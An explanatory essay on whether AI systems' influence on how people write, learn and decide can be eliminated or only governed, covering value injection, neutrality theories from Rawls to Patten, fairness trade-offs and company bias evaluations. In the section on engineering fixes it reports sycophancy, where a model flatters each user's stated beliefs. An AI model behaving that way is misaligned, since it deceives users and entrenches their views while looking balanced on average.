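# Can an AI system's influence on society be eliminated, or only governed?

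## What it means for an AI system to influence a society

An AI system influences a society when it changes how people there write, learn or decide. A chatbot that drafts letters to a newspaper may make them sound milder than the senders feel. An assistant that explains a new law to voters has to choose which consequences to mention, and that choice affects what they learn about the law. Both effects can occur without a designer intending them. The systems discussed here are mostly language models, which compute which words are likely to follow a given text, and the chatbots and writing tools that companies build on them.

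People disagree about whether this influence can be eliminated. Some hold that it comes with the use of AI, so a society can limit it and hold someone accountable for it but cannot abolish it. Others think it is a fault that engineers can fix, or that people can avoid it by keeping AI out of certain conversations. Much of the disagreement is about what "influence" and "eliminate" mean.

### AI-mediated communication

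*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines its subject as communication between people in which a computational agent acts for one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to pursue some goal. The software helps shape the content, unlike a telephone line, which only carries it. The system may correct a spelling or write the whole letter, and it may wait for approval or act alone. It may serve the sender or the receiver, so the definition also covers a reader who has software translate or summarise an incoming message.

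Their example for writing is Gmail's smart reply, which offers the recipient of an email a few ready-made answers. In education, a student might paste a chapter of a history textbook into a chatbot and ask for an explanation. The historian's account then reaches the student with the chatbot's wording and emphasis. In decision support, a patient might have a chatbot summarise a specialist's letter before choosing between two treatments.

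Hancock and colleagues exclude conversations with a bot that represents nobody, such as Apple's Siri, and the algorithms that rank posts in a news feed. The dispute over influence does include conversations with such bots, because people learn and make decisions by talking to chatbots directly. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) gives the example of a medical advice app that tells its user to seek therapy immediately. That advice doesn't come from another person, but it may change what the user does.

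ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), an account of the company's press briefing of 2 December 2026. The message figures date from July 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. They sent roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, and writing made up 24% of use, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports from a working paper by OpenAI and Harvard researchers on consumer accounts. That comes to about 600 million writing requests a day. The number is probably higher today, but scaling it up in line with user numbers would be unreliable because writing's share had dropped from 36% within a year. Tutoring accounted for about one message in ten, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

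In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), writing was still among the three leading uses, along with practical guidance and searching for information. These categories describe kinds of task, not subjects, so they don't show how many people bring political questions to a chatbot. They also cover only one company's product, though that product dominates its market. When the product had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long in it as in all other AI apps combined. A slant in one widely used model therefore reaches far more people than a slant in one newspaper would.

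### How values get into a language model

Embedded values are preferences about what is good, important or reasonable that appear in a system's outputs, whether or not anyone intended them. They can enter a system in at least five ways.

The earliest source of influence is the training text. Developers train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe as ranging from Wikipedia to code repositories. Some outlooks appear often in this text and others hardly at all. Hancock and colleagues expect systems trained on human communication to replicate and amplify its biases.

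In the next stage, preference training, human or automated raters score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers that score highest. If raters reward a confident tone, the model will sound confident even on questions that don't warrant it, whether or not any rater has a political agenda.

Companies also write rules for how their models should behave, such as what to refuse, how to handle a contested question, and when to volunteer a warning. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. A rule can reflect a value without looking political. Hancock and colleagues discuss Just Not Sorry, a browser extension aimed at women that flags phrases such as "I think" in their emails as undermining the message. The advice may help a particular writer, but it also presents a brasher style as correct.

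The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives the model before it receives the user's words. Users usually do not see these instructions. Of the routes, the system prompt is the easiest to change, because edits take effect without retraining.

Last, the user's own request affects the answer. Someone who asks for "the strongest case against the new tax" has chosen the slant, but wording also matters in less obvious ways. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) asked LaMDA, a 2022 Google model, nearly equivalent versions of a question about family. The answers differed depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

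Because users also shape what a system writes, researchers who look for directional bias, a consistent shift of texts towards one side of an issue, measure it against what the human writer said. A one-sided letter written for a one-sided person doesn't show that the system is biased. Bias is also harder to remove because it can come from several sources. A company can delete a loaded instruction from its system prompt in an afternoon, but this doesn't remove what the model learned from its training text and raters.

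### Two senses of "value injection"

In the debate about AI's influence on society, "value injection" means that a system's embedded values pass into a society's communication, whether or not anyone intends it. Machine-learning researchers use the same term for deliberately giving a model a chosen set of values.

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) give an example of the technical use in *From Values to Opinions*. They wanted to predict how people would answer opinion surveys without the expense of running them. They started with psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, including security, tradition and self-direction, each scored from 1 to 6. The survey answers of 54,763 people in 28 European countries gave them 128 value profiles, 100 for clusters of like-minded respondents and 28 for national averages. They then trained a separate version of LLaMA-7B, a small language model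 from Meta, on each profile.

One training exercise uses a stock of arguments, each labelled with the values it expresses. For each argument, the procedure takes the profile's lowest score on those values. If that score reaches a set threshold, the model learns to produce "I would say" followed by the argument; if not, it learns "I would not say". One profile scores 4.2 on tradition, 3.1 on security and 2.1 on self-direction. If the threshold is 3, the model learns to endorse an argument that appeals to tradition and security, because the lowest score is 3.1, and to disown one that appeals to tradition and self-direction, because the lowest score is 2.1. In another exercise, the model learns to state on a six-point scale how far a given value is "like me".

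Afterwards the models filled in a standard values questionnaire. Their average error against the target profile was 0.034, where zero is a perfect match. The same LLaMA model without the training, given the profile only in its prompt, had an error of 0.189, and ChatGPT, prompted the same way, had 0.146. The comparison somewhat favors the trained models, because the questionnaire resembles the "like me" exercise. The trained models also predicted stances on particular social and political issues better, though by a smaller margin (0.099 against 0.137 for the best alternative). At least in the models of 2023, training fixed values more firmly than instructions did.

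Both sides of the wider dispute can use this result. If developers can set a model's values, then any given model's slant results from choices that could have been different. But each of the 128 profiles belonged to some group of people, and a flat profile, with equal weight on every value, would also have been a choice. Models trained on large collections of text may inherently lack personality, as Kang and colleagues remark, but they can still be partial, just as a crowd with no single personality can split sixty to forty.

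### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is the broadest of these terms. It covers any difference a system makes to what people say, believe or do, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, smart replies could make email more cheerful even if nobody set out to do so. Hancock and colleagues cite a finding that smart replies in text messaging tended to be overly positive ("sounds great!"). They point out that at Gmail's scale the habit could spread to people who never use the feature, because correspondents adapt to each other's language.

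Numbers, like words, can influence people. Johnson examines automated estimates of property values, which summarise a market but can also affect real prices and behaviour, and these effects feed back into the system.

In persuasion, a speaker tries to get a listener to believe or do something, and the listener can in principle see the attempt and weigh the reasons. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's analysis, the medical app's instruction succeeds if it moves the user to act, but it is good only if the user has reason to pursue the goal. Persuasion can therefore succeed even when the listener has no reason to pursue the goal.

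Manipulation bypasses the listener's judgement. Hancock and colleagues mention deceiving people in ways that matter, such as by exploiting cognitive weaknesses or inducing false beliefs. They think the border between manipulation and persuasion depends on how vulnerable the parties are, what the communicator intends and what follows from the act. Software that opens a blinking person's eyes in a photograph misrepresents the facts but bothers almost nobody, while a fabricated video meant to deceive is at the other extreme. Business partners may expect strategically polished messages from each other that would count as deception between lovers.

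These distinctions matter when choosing remedies. A ban on manipulation would not cover the cheerful emails, and a company could truthfully deny trying to persuade anyone while its product changed the tone of a whole country's correspondence. Most of the influence in dispute is similarly unaimed.

### Three things that "eliminating the influence" could mean

On the strictest reading, eliminating an AI system's influence means removing all values from it, so that its training, rules and instructions embody no preference about what is good, important or reasonable. It is hard to say how such a system would summarize a text, since a summary has to treat some points as more important than others. Johnson writes of property reports that people who abstract data from the world and rework it "cannot help but include perspectives and biases". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask what it would mean for a language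 model to be unbiased, which of several conceptions of bias should guide corrections, and when unbiased language is the right goal. They consider scientific discussion, democratic debate and creative exchange separately because each has different ideals of good speech.

On a weaker reading, the system may embody all sorts of preferences, provided that its texts do not on balance shift towards one side. Researchers can test this by comparing what people wrote with what the system made of it. But a system can pass this test and still distort how public debate looks. Suppose that, on a scale of opinion from 0 to 100, an assistant makes supporters at 70 read like 75 and opponents at 30 read like 25. With equal numbers on each side, the average stays at 50, but the public seems more divided than it is. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions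 of AI users and their opinions*, found that AI help did make writers of political paragraphs seem more extreme.

Elimination could also mean that the system has no effect on what people think. To test this, researchers have to measure the opinions of readers and writers, because they can't tell from the texts alone. Röttger and colleagues accordingly separate the question of how a writer comes across differently from the question of how this affects readers' trust and attitudes. A slanted system meets this definition if nobody adopts its slant, while even a perfectly balanced one can fail to meet it, because someone who has heard only one side of an argument may well change their mind after reading a fair account of both. Few people would want to prevent that, so "no effect" is an odd goal for a useful tool, although it is the reading closest to the ordinary sense of "no influence".

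People in this debate often talk past each other because they mean different things by "influence". Suppose a company audits its chatbot, finds as many answers leaning one way as the other, and announces that the bias is gone. One critic replies that somebody still had to decide what a good answer looks like. Another objects that people still change their minds after using the product. The company means net direction, the first critic means values in the system, and the second means effects on opinion, so all of them can be right.

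Political philosophers such as John Rawls and Joseph Raz discussed a similar distinction between two kinds of state neutrality. Neutrality of aim means not intending to favour any view, while neutrality of effect means not changing how views fare in society, whatever anyone intended. A developer can sincerely promise neutrality of aim without knowing whether the product is neutral in effect.

### The main positions

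The structural claim is that value injection follows from using AI to communicate, learn and decide, so nobody can remove it while the use continues. Those who regard the slant as a removable defect reply that it belongs to particular systems and that developers can find and correct it. Advocates of abstention hold that a society can avoid the influence where it matters most by keeping AI out of some kinds of communication. Advocates of governance hold that institutions should limit whatever influence remains, disclose it and make someone answerable for it.

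The first two of these views differ on a question that Röttger and colleagues identify and that experiments can address. The question is whether developers can separate the properties of AI-written text that please its users from those that distort what the users meant. If they can, they have a practical way to remove the distortion. Otherwise, some distortion may be inherent in the help.

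## The case that the influence cannot be removed

The structural claim covers every AI system that people might use to write, learn or decide, including systems not yet built. Its defenders therefore argue from what any such system has to do, rather than from slants in current chatbots, which later versions might lack. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of argument about politics. It defines political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and concludes that an AI system can approach neutrality but cannot reach it.

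An older debate about machines helps show how much proponents of this view have to prove. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) distinguishes claims about a particular design from claims about a whole technology. Winner's best-known example that involves no ill intent is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew, and by the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of no one who had argued that the developers planned these effects.

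A technology can therefore favor one group without anyone intending it, which matters for language models because most developers sincerely deny having a political aim. But the harvester had its effects because it was large and expensive, and a small, cheap one might have had different effects. Winner thought it much harder to show that a technology requires certain power relations however people design it, and the structural claim is of this kind.

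### Selection

The most general argument starts from the fact that answers are finite:

1. An answer leaves out some of the relevant material and puts some of the rest first.
2. Deciding what to leave out and what to put first requires a standard of importance.
3. A standard of importance is a value.
4. So every answer embodies a value.

Many different summaries of a dispute can all be accurate, as an invented example shows. A city council will vote on Tuesday on whether to raise the minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour, and a resident asks a chatbot for a 100-word summary. About 9,000 residents earn less than $15, and rents have risen 20% since the last increase. The council's economists estimate that the average affected worker would gain $3,000 a year after counting lost jobs. They expect about 300 lost jobs, with a range from zero to 700. The hospital workers' union supports the increase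 and says its members cannot afford to live near their jobs. The restaurant association opposes it, and 40% of its members said in a survey that they would cut hours. A neighbouring city made the same change two years ago, and employment there has since grown by 2%, compared with 3% across the region. Several council members have suggested $13.50.

Here is one accurate summary:

The council is considering raising the minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour. About 9,000 residents earn less than $15, and rents have risen 20% since the last increase. The council's economists estimate that the average affected worker would gain $3,000 a year. The hospital workers' union, which supports the increase, says its members cannot afford to live near their jobs. The restaurant association opposes the increase. The economists expect the increase to eliminate about 300 jobs, though the loss could be zero.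 Employment has grown in a neighbouring city since it made the same change two years ago.

Here is another:

The council is considering raising the minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour. Its economists expect the change to eliminate about 300 jobs, and possibly as many as 700. They also estimate that the average affected worker would gain $3,000 a year. In a survey by the restaurant association, 40% of its members said they would cut hours. A neighbouring city made the same change two years ago, and its employment has since grown more slowly than the region's. The hospital workers' union supports the increase, citing a 20% rise in rents.

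And one that tries to be even-handed:

Council members disagree over raising the minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour. Supporters, led by the hospital workers' union, point to rents that have risen 20% and to 9,000 residents who earn less than $15. Opponents, led by the restaurant association, point to a survey in which 40% of its members said they would cut hours. The council's economists expect a gain of $3,000 a year for the average affected worker and a loss of about 300 jobs, with a range from zero to 700. Several members have suggested a compromise of $13.50. The vote is on Tuesday.

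A fact-checker would pass all three summaries. The wage summary gives the lower end of the job-loss range and the jobs summary gives the upper end. One reports that employment in the neighbouring city grew and the other that it lagged, and both statements are true. The even-handed version gives the two camps 23 and 21 words, but it leaves out the neighbouring city, the only evidence of what happened after a comparable increase. It also presents the question as a contest between two organisations, so it doesn't mention people looking for their first job.

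Even a summary that included every fact would have to put one of them first. Ordering the facts at random would treat a survey by an interested party as equal to the economists' estimate. Fisher and colleagues note that presenting every reasonable viewpoint is difficult in a similar way, because somebody has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable, and a long enough list overwhelms the reader.

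If "eliminating the influence" means removing all values from a system, the selection argument succeeds. A critic could object to premise 3 because a rule such as "mention large effects before small ones" is hardly political, and the union and the restaurant association might both accept it. But the definition of embedded values used here includes preferences about what is important, so the rule still counts. This broad definition makes the conclusion easy to defend but also rather weak. The argument doesn't show that a system's influence favors one side overall, because a chatbot could lead with wages in one dispute and with jobs in the next, and a developer could check that its choices balance out.

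### The missing neutral point

Somebody who worries about slant may suggest that a chatbot should stay in the middle, or failing that, stay silent. Fisher and colleagues reject both suggestions:

1. A neutral response favors no position.
2. The middle is itself a position, which people on both sides reject.
3. Silence favors whichever side is already stronger.
4. So neither the middle nor silence is neutral.

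In the wage dispute, a chatbot that leans towards compromise sides with a council member who wants $13.50 against both the union and the restaurant association. If it declines to discuss the matter, the wage stays at $12 unless somebody else persuades the council, and the camp with more money for leaflets keeps its advantage. An evasive answer can also influence people. Fisher and colleagues imagine asking a model what share of the budget should go to schools. If it replies "The current allocation for K-12 education is 30%", a reader may take this fact as an endorsement of 30%.

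Political philosophers have also debated whether the state can be neutral by declining to judge moral questions. In a review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) recalls that Stephen Douglas, an American senator, wanted national policy in the 1850s to take no side on the morality of slavery. His opponent Abraham Lincoln replied that setting the question aside made sense only for someone who did not think slavery a grave wrong. Declining to judge harmed the people who were enslaved. Few questions that people ask a chatbot are like slavery, but the case shows that declining to judge is not inherently neutral.

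Premise 2 can't establish a net direction without facts about where people stand. Suppose that people place themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 and that a chatbot moves everyone a quarter of the way towards 50. If half the population stands at 70 and half at 30, they end up at 65 and 35 and the average stays at 50, so there is no net direction. If 80% stand at 70 and 20% at 30, the same pull lowers the average from 62 to 59.

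Premise 3 does specify a direction of influence, but only relative to some baseline. A chatbot that refuses to discuss wages changes very little compared with a world without chatbots, but its refusal hurts the side with fewer other ways to be heard if the baseline is a world where everyone gets a good explanation of the dispute. Fisher and colleagues don't say which baseline is right.

Another reply doesn't need a midpoint. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Patten argues that a state can be neutral by accommodating rival ways of life equally, regardless of how they then fare. He calls this neutrality of treatment. He compares a philanthropist who gives two projects equal sums with one who gives each whatever it needs to be equally successful. He also describes a town that lets any group book a field for the sport it prefers. Softball flourishes and cricket doesn't, because only a handful of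 people want to play cricket, but the town has treated both alike.

A chatbot could meet a similar standard by giving the union organiser and the restaurant owner equally good help with their letters. It wouldn't need an opinion about the wage or a position on any scale. Researchers could test this by sending matched requests from both sides.

Defenders of the structural claim can answer that somebody still has to decide what counts as equal help and who counts as a rival camp. Patten would partly agree. He bases neutrality on a value that is not itself neutral, that people should have a fair opportunity to pursue their own idea of a good life, and he does not extend neutrality to outlooks that would deny others that opportunity. His reply therefore leaves values in the system, but it undermines the inference that matters for net direction, from "there is no neutral point" to "every system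 takes sides between the parties".

### Training

The arguments so far would apply to a model that had dropped out of the sky. The next one concerns how developers actually make models:

1. A model gets its dispositions from training text, from raters' scores and from developers' rules.
2. Particular people produced all of these, and those people had values.
3. Training passes on some of those values.
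4. So the model has values that came from particular people.

*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) traced this path for GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. English made up 93% of its training data, and French, the next largest, 1.8%. At the time, English made up about 45% of the language on the internet and was the first language of about 5% of the world's people. These figures describe an old model, but the paper's observation about internet access doesn't depend on the model's age. Only about half of humanity was online in 2021, so even a developer who collected the entire internet in every language would have missed a large part of the world's opinions.

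Values also reach the training text in forms that a filter would miss. Australians call conspicuously successful people "tall poppies", usually implying that they should be cut down to size. A model can learn what the term means without adopting the egalitarian attitude behind it, or it may pick up the attitude even though no sentence in the data states it. When Johnson and colleagues gave GPT-3 texts expressing values from several countries, some of those values changed in the output.

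Training a model on a perfectly representative sample of humanity wouldn't remove its influence. A model trained to produce likely text would tend to reproduce majority views, and weighting minorities more heavily would also be a decision. Johnson and colleagues compare text generation to a randomised direct democracy, in which the dominant values in the data can override those in a user's text.

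Unlike selection, training gives a reason to expect a net direction. If the sources lean one way, the model probably will too, but developers can at least partly correct this. Kang and colleagues moved a small model towards 128 different value profiles by training it on them, so the origin of a model's values doesn't determine which values it ends up with. Fisher and colleagues are also more cautious on the technical side than their title suggests. They describe the complete removal of bias as "an unsolved research challenge", which may still be solved.

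They add that language models' answers vary by chance, so a model that is neutral on average may still give a slanted answer. That matters to someone who asks once and acts on the reply. Across millions of users, though, independent slants in opposite directions cancel out, so this point does not support the idea of a lasting tilt in public debate.

### Ranking

People also ask AI systems which school, treatment or job candidate to choose. A system that ranks the options needs something that the facts about them cannot supply:

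1. Options usually differ on more than one criterion.
2. Putting them in a single order requires weights for the criteria, unless one option is at least as good on all of them.
3. Facts about the options don't determine the weights.
4. So the order depends on somebody's judgement of what matters.

Suppose one school scores 90 for exam results and 60 for pupils' wellbeing, and another scores 70 and 85. With equal weights, their totals are 75 and 77.5, so the second school ranks higher. If exam results count for 60% of the total, the scores become 78 and 76 and the order reverses. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because using them means counting a point of wellbeing as worth exactly as much as a point of exam results.

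The problem persists even when everyone agrees that the ranking should be fair, because fairness has several definitions. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, review proofs that no system can satisfy certain common definitions together. One proof, by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, uses this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that a bank's system flags borrowers who it predicts will default. In the equation, p is the share of a group who default, PPV is the share of flagged borrowers who default, FNR is the share of defaulters the system misses, and FPR is the share of reliable borrowers it flags. Suppose also that, in each of two groups, 80% of the borrowers it flags default and it misses 20% of defaulters. If half of the first group defaults, the equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. If a fifth of the second group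 defaults, the rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. A reliable borrower in the first group is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the second.

The bank could equalise the wrongful flags, but then its flags would be less reliable for one group or it would miss more of that group's defaulters. It could avoid this trade-off only if its predictions were perfect or both groups defaulted at the same rate. But Dai and Xiao also cite a study by Bell and colleagues, who tested 18 real datasets and found many models that came close to satisfying the conflicting definitions at once, provided that small differences were acceptable. The mathematics rules out perfect fairness on every definition but leaves a fair amount of room for compromise, and somebody still has to decide which differences are small enough to accept.

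By this argument, any particular list reflects a value judgement and also has a direction, because it ranks one school or borrower above another, but that doesn't mean the system leans towards one side of politics. If the developer lets users set the weights, a parent who gives exam results 60% has made that judgement herself. The system's values then have less influence, though the developer still chose which criteria to offer and how to score wellbeing.

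### Education

A pupil learns more from a teacher than the syllabus lists. Educationists call the rest the hidden curriculum: what counts as a good answer, who speaks with authority, which lives appear in the examples. The argument for AI tutors runs as follows:

1. Teaching needs examples, a tone and a standard of good work.
2. Each of these presents some things as normal.
3. Pupils learn what is normal from the way a teacher presents it.
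4. So teaching with an AI system passes on norms as well as facts.

An AI tutor that sets percentage problems about shop discounts and mortgages treats buying and borrowing as ordinary parts of life. If it praises every pupil who stands out from the class, it takes a side on whether standing out is good. Few parents would call either lesson political. A developer who wrote problems about communal farming instead would not remove the influence, because the tutor would then present communal farming as normal.

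Rawls conceded a version of this point about schools. He thought the state should require little of religious communities that want to live apart from the modern world, but that their children should at least learn their constitutional rights, including that leaving a religion is not a crime. Critics replied that such lessons would bring the children up as liberals, whatever the state intended. Rawls granted that this might happen to some children and thought a society may have to accept it, often with regret.

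This argument seems to show more than the others because its conclusion mentions pupils, but that part of the conclusion depends on premise 3, which is about how pupils respond. Many lessons have no lasting effect on the children who sit through them. Without premise 3, the argument shows that an AI tutor presents some things as normal, so values are present in the system. It shows a net direction only if the tutor presents the same things as normal to most of its pupils.

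### Aim, procedure and effect

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished procedural neutrality from neutrality of aim, which concerns intentions, and neutrality of effect, which concerns results. An arrangement is procedurally neutral if people can justify it by a procedure that relies on no moral values, or only on values such as impartiality and consistency.

Rawls claimed only neutrality of aim for his theory. He thought his principles of justice were too substantive to be procedurally neutral, and he gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable. Any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier and others harder. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state will lose followers in a free country, even if no official wants to harm it. Trying to cancel all such effects would be futile, because the measures used would have effects of their own.

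Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), also thought it impossible to be neutral about which ideals people will come to adopt. Patten reaches a similar conclusion by asking which policies would meet this standard of neutrality. Freedom of speech and religion would not, because both make unpopular ways of life harder to sustain than they would be in a country that prevented people from leaving them. A standard that even basic liberties fail isn't much use for telling good policies from bad ones.

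Rawls held that the unavoidable decline of some ways of life is neither arbitrary bias nor injustice, so his view does not straightforwardly support the structural claim. Raz insisted that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues build on that remark to propose eight techniques for approximating it. On either view, someone can accept that a chatbot will always affect how opinions fare and still ask for less slant or a fairer kind of influence.

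Rawls could also take for granted something that defenders of the structural claim cannot. Schools, courts and families shape people over many years, and he thought it common sense that institutions influence which beliefs gain followers. Whether a few paragraphs from a chatbot do the same is an open factual question. The argument from the system to society needs a further premise about uptake, the degree to which people adopt the values or opinions in the AI text they use:

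1. The system's texts lean in some direction.
2. People who use the texts adopt some of that lean.
3. So their opinions move in that direction.

If a letter-writer who stands at 60 on an issue receives a draft that reads like 66 and adopts a tenth of the difference, she ends up at 60.6. If she adopts none of it, she stays at 60, however slanted the draft was. The arguments from selection, the missing neutral point, training and ranking could all be sound in a society where everyone ignored what chatbots wrote. The education argument avoids this problem only because one of its premises assumes that people adopt some of what chatbots write.

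Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can fully check neutrality of aim or effect, because an observer can't be certain what a developer intended or what consequences an action will have. But a system could be neutral even if nobody could prove it. Experiments can also reduce the uncertainty about consequences by comparing people who used a system with people who didn't.

### The objection that everything carries values

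Newspapers choose what to report, textbooks teach norms, and exam boards decide how much each criterion counts. Languages carry values too, often without their speakers noticing. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with Marshall McLuhan's image of a fish that cannot see the water it swims in. A critic may say that if the structural claim holds for every medium people have ever used, it is true but trivial, since nobody proposes to regulate English for not being neutral.

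Defenders of the claim usually accept that older media carry values, but reply that AI systems differ in four ways. First, they work at a larger scale, since a single chatbot can help write far more letters than any newspaper could print. Second, their influence is more uniform, because a few models serve people who would once have read different newspapers and asked different teachers. Third, their values are hard to see. A reader usually knows a newspaper's politics, but a chatbot's user rarely sees its system prompt, and a letter written with its help goes out under the sender's name. Fourth, a handful of companies control the models, and a company can change how its chatbot answers everybody far faster than anyone could change the English language.

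None of the four is new by itself. National broadcasters had scale, and a ministry that prescribes one history textbook has both sameness and central control. A tool that combines all four and also helps write private letters is unusual. Sameness is the weakest of the four, because answers vary with the user's wording, and Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. A chatbot that told each user what they wanted to hear would have a different influence from one that told everyone the same thing.

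The reply explains why a value that would be harmless in one newspaper might matter in a chatbot, but it gives much less support to the claim that the influence cannot be removed. Scale, sameness, low visibility and central control depend on markets, company policy and law, and a society could change any of these while continuing to use AI. Winner similarly distinguished between deciding whether to adopt a technology and deciding on its features afterwards. Long after growers had adopted the tomato harvester, engineers added electronic sorters, which changed the machine's effect on the balance of wealth and power in Californian farming. Central control even helps the opponents of the structural claim, because a company that can tilt every answer in an afternoon can correct them just as quickly.

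## The case that the influence can be eliminated

People who think a society can eliminate AI's influence disagree about where that influence comes from. Some philosophers hold that tools have no values, so there is nothing in the machine to remove. Engineers who consider slant a removable defect attribute it to particular models, while people who advocate not using AI often accept that every model carries values.

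### Values belong to people

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014) that artifacts neither have nor contain values. For Pitt, a value is a person's endorsement of a state of affairs, which moves that person to act. A gun doesn't endorse anything, so whatever is good or bad about a shooting is attributable to the person who fired.

Pitt applies this to Winner's most famous example, the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses specified low bridges to keep buses, and the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on them, away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's reply doesn't depend on whether it is true. If Moses was prejudiced, the prejudice was his, and anyone inspecting the bridges would find only stone and pavement. It is also unclear whose values a large artifact would contain, since many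 people with different aims usually help make it. That is certainly true of language models, whose training text alone has a vast number of authors.

Boaz Miller replies in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) that an artifact's material properties give it a place in the moral and political order. These properties make some actions easy and others impossible. A low bridge blocks tall buses whatever their drivers believe, and it still does after its planner has died. Miller thinks talk of values in artifacts is more than a figure of speech, and that researchers can look for these values empirically.

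In *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014), Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes argue that an artifact embodies a value only if its designers made it to serve that value and it is fit to do so, as a sea dike serves safety. By this definition, a chatbot's slant would be a mere side effect if no developer had planned it. The definition is useful for deciding what designers deserve credit for, but a slanted letter drafted by the chatbot has the same effect on its readers whether or not anyone planned the slant.

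This debate is mostly about objects, such as pens, that leave the content of an action to the person who performs it. But if a resident asks a chatbot to "write to the council about the wage increase", the chatbot supplies nearly all the words of the letter. Suppose she sends the same request to two chatbots, and one letter opens with rising rents while the other opens with job losses. Her values can't explain the difference, because they were the same both times.

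Pitt could answer that the chatbots endorse neither letter, and that all the values belong to the developers, who made choices in training, and the resident, who chose to send the result. That may be right, but it makes his thesis one about who holds values and who is responsible for them. The choice of chatbot could still affect the letters the council receives.

When the resident reads the draft before sending it, she is likely to catch only large departures from her own opinion, even if, as a defender of neutral tools may say, she makes a sentence her own by approving it. Suppose that a thousand letter-writers all hold opinions at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that each will sign anything between 50 and 70 because it still sounds like them. If a chatbot always drafts at 66, they will all sign. The council then receives letters six points above the senders' opinions, though every sender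 can honestly say that she agrees with hers. Somebody would have to compare many letters with what their senders would have written alone to notice the difference.

### Slant as an engineering fault

Developers can change a model's values a good deal, which is the main reason to regard its slant as a fault they could repair. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a survey of what researchers then believed, Bowman (2023) pointed out that a model needn't keep the values of its training text, because developers can use preference training to guide it towards "a persona and set of values more or less of their choosing".

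Bowman also explained why the values a model is trained to follow needn't be the developers' own. In a method called constitutional AI, a developer trains the model to follow a written list of norms, and outsiders could write that list. Bowman imagined standards bodies that would collect opinions on acceptable behaviour and distil them into constitutions for developers to adopt. He also cited cases in which showing a model more examples of unwanted behaviour early in training made it easier to suppress later.

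None of this produces a model without values. For any group, developers could perhaps train a model that doesn't express that group's values, but it doesn't follow that they could train one that expresses no one's values. Each of Bowman's methods replaces one set of preferences with another. Raters have to reward some responses over others, and a constitution without norms wouldn't change the model.

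Bowman also doubted that developers could hold a chosen set of values in place, arguing in another of his eight points that no technique reliably steered the models of early 2023. One failure he described is sycophancy, in which a model answers subjective questions to flatter the user's stated beliefs. A sycophantic chatbot might tell a union organiser that a wage increase is wise and a restaurant owner that it is reckless. These answers would cancel out, so an engineer who looked only at the average would find nothing to fix, even though both users had become more certain of their views.

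Engineers can accept that a model always has some values and still try to remove its net slant. To do so, they have to measure that slant, and most of the difficulty is in choosing how.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states the company's aim that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* (2025), the company tested its models with about 500 prompts on roughly 100 topics, framing each topic from five ideological perspectives. In the wage dispute, one prompt might ask why greedy employers keep pay so low, and another why the council wants to destroy jobs.

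A language model then grades the replies for five faults: belittling the user's view, amplifying the user's political tone, expressing a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing to answer without good reason. On this measure, the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than two of their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3. The models stayed close to objective on neutrally worded prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*.

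OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. Users sent 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, so a rate of 0.01% would mean 250,000 such responses a day. The percentage is low partly because the total includes responses on every subject, such as recipes and computer code. If one message in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses could be as much as 1% of the political ones.

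OpenAI decided what counts as neutral. As AI News' *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5* explains, the company paired every prompt with a reference answer that shows what neutrality should look like under its own Model Spec. The list of faults also reflects preferences. It treats amplifying a user's tone as a fault, so the ideal reply to an angry question is calm. A tenant who writes furiously about evictions may feel that a calm answer softens the criticism of her landlord.

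Anthropic uses a different method, which it described in November 2025 and had applied to each of its models since February of that year. Testers send a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides and compare the replies. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* describes a test with 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, in which the grader considers clarity, depth, tone and structure. The method comes close to Patten's neutrality of treatment.

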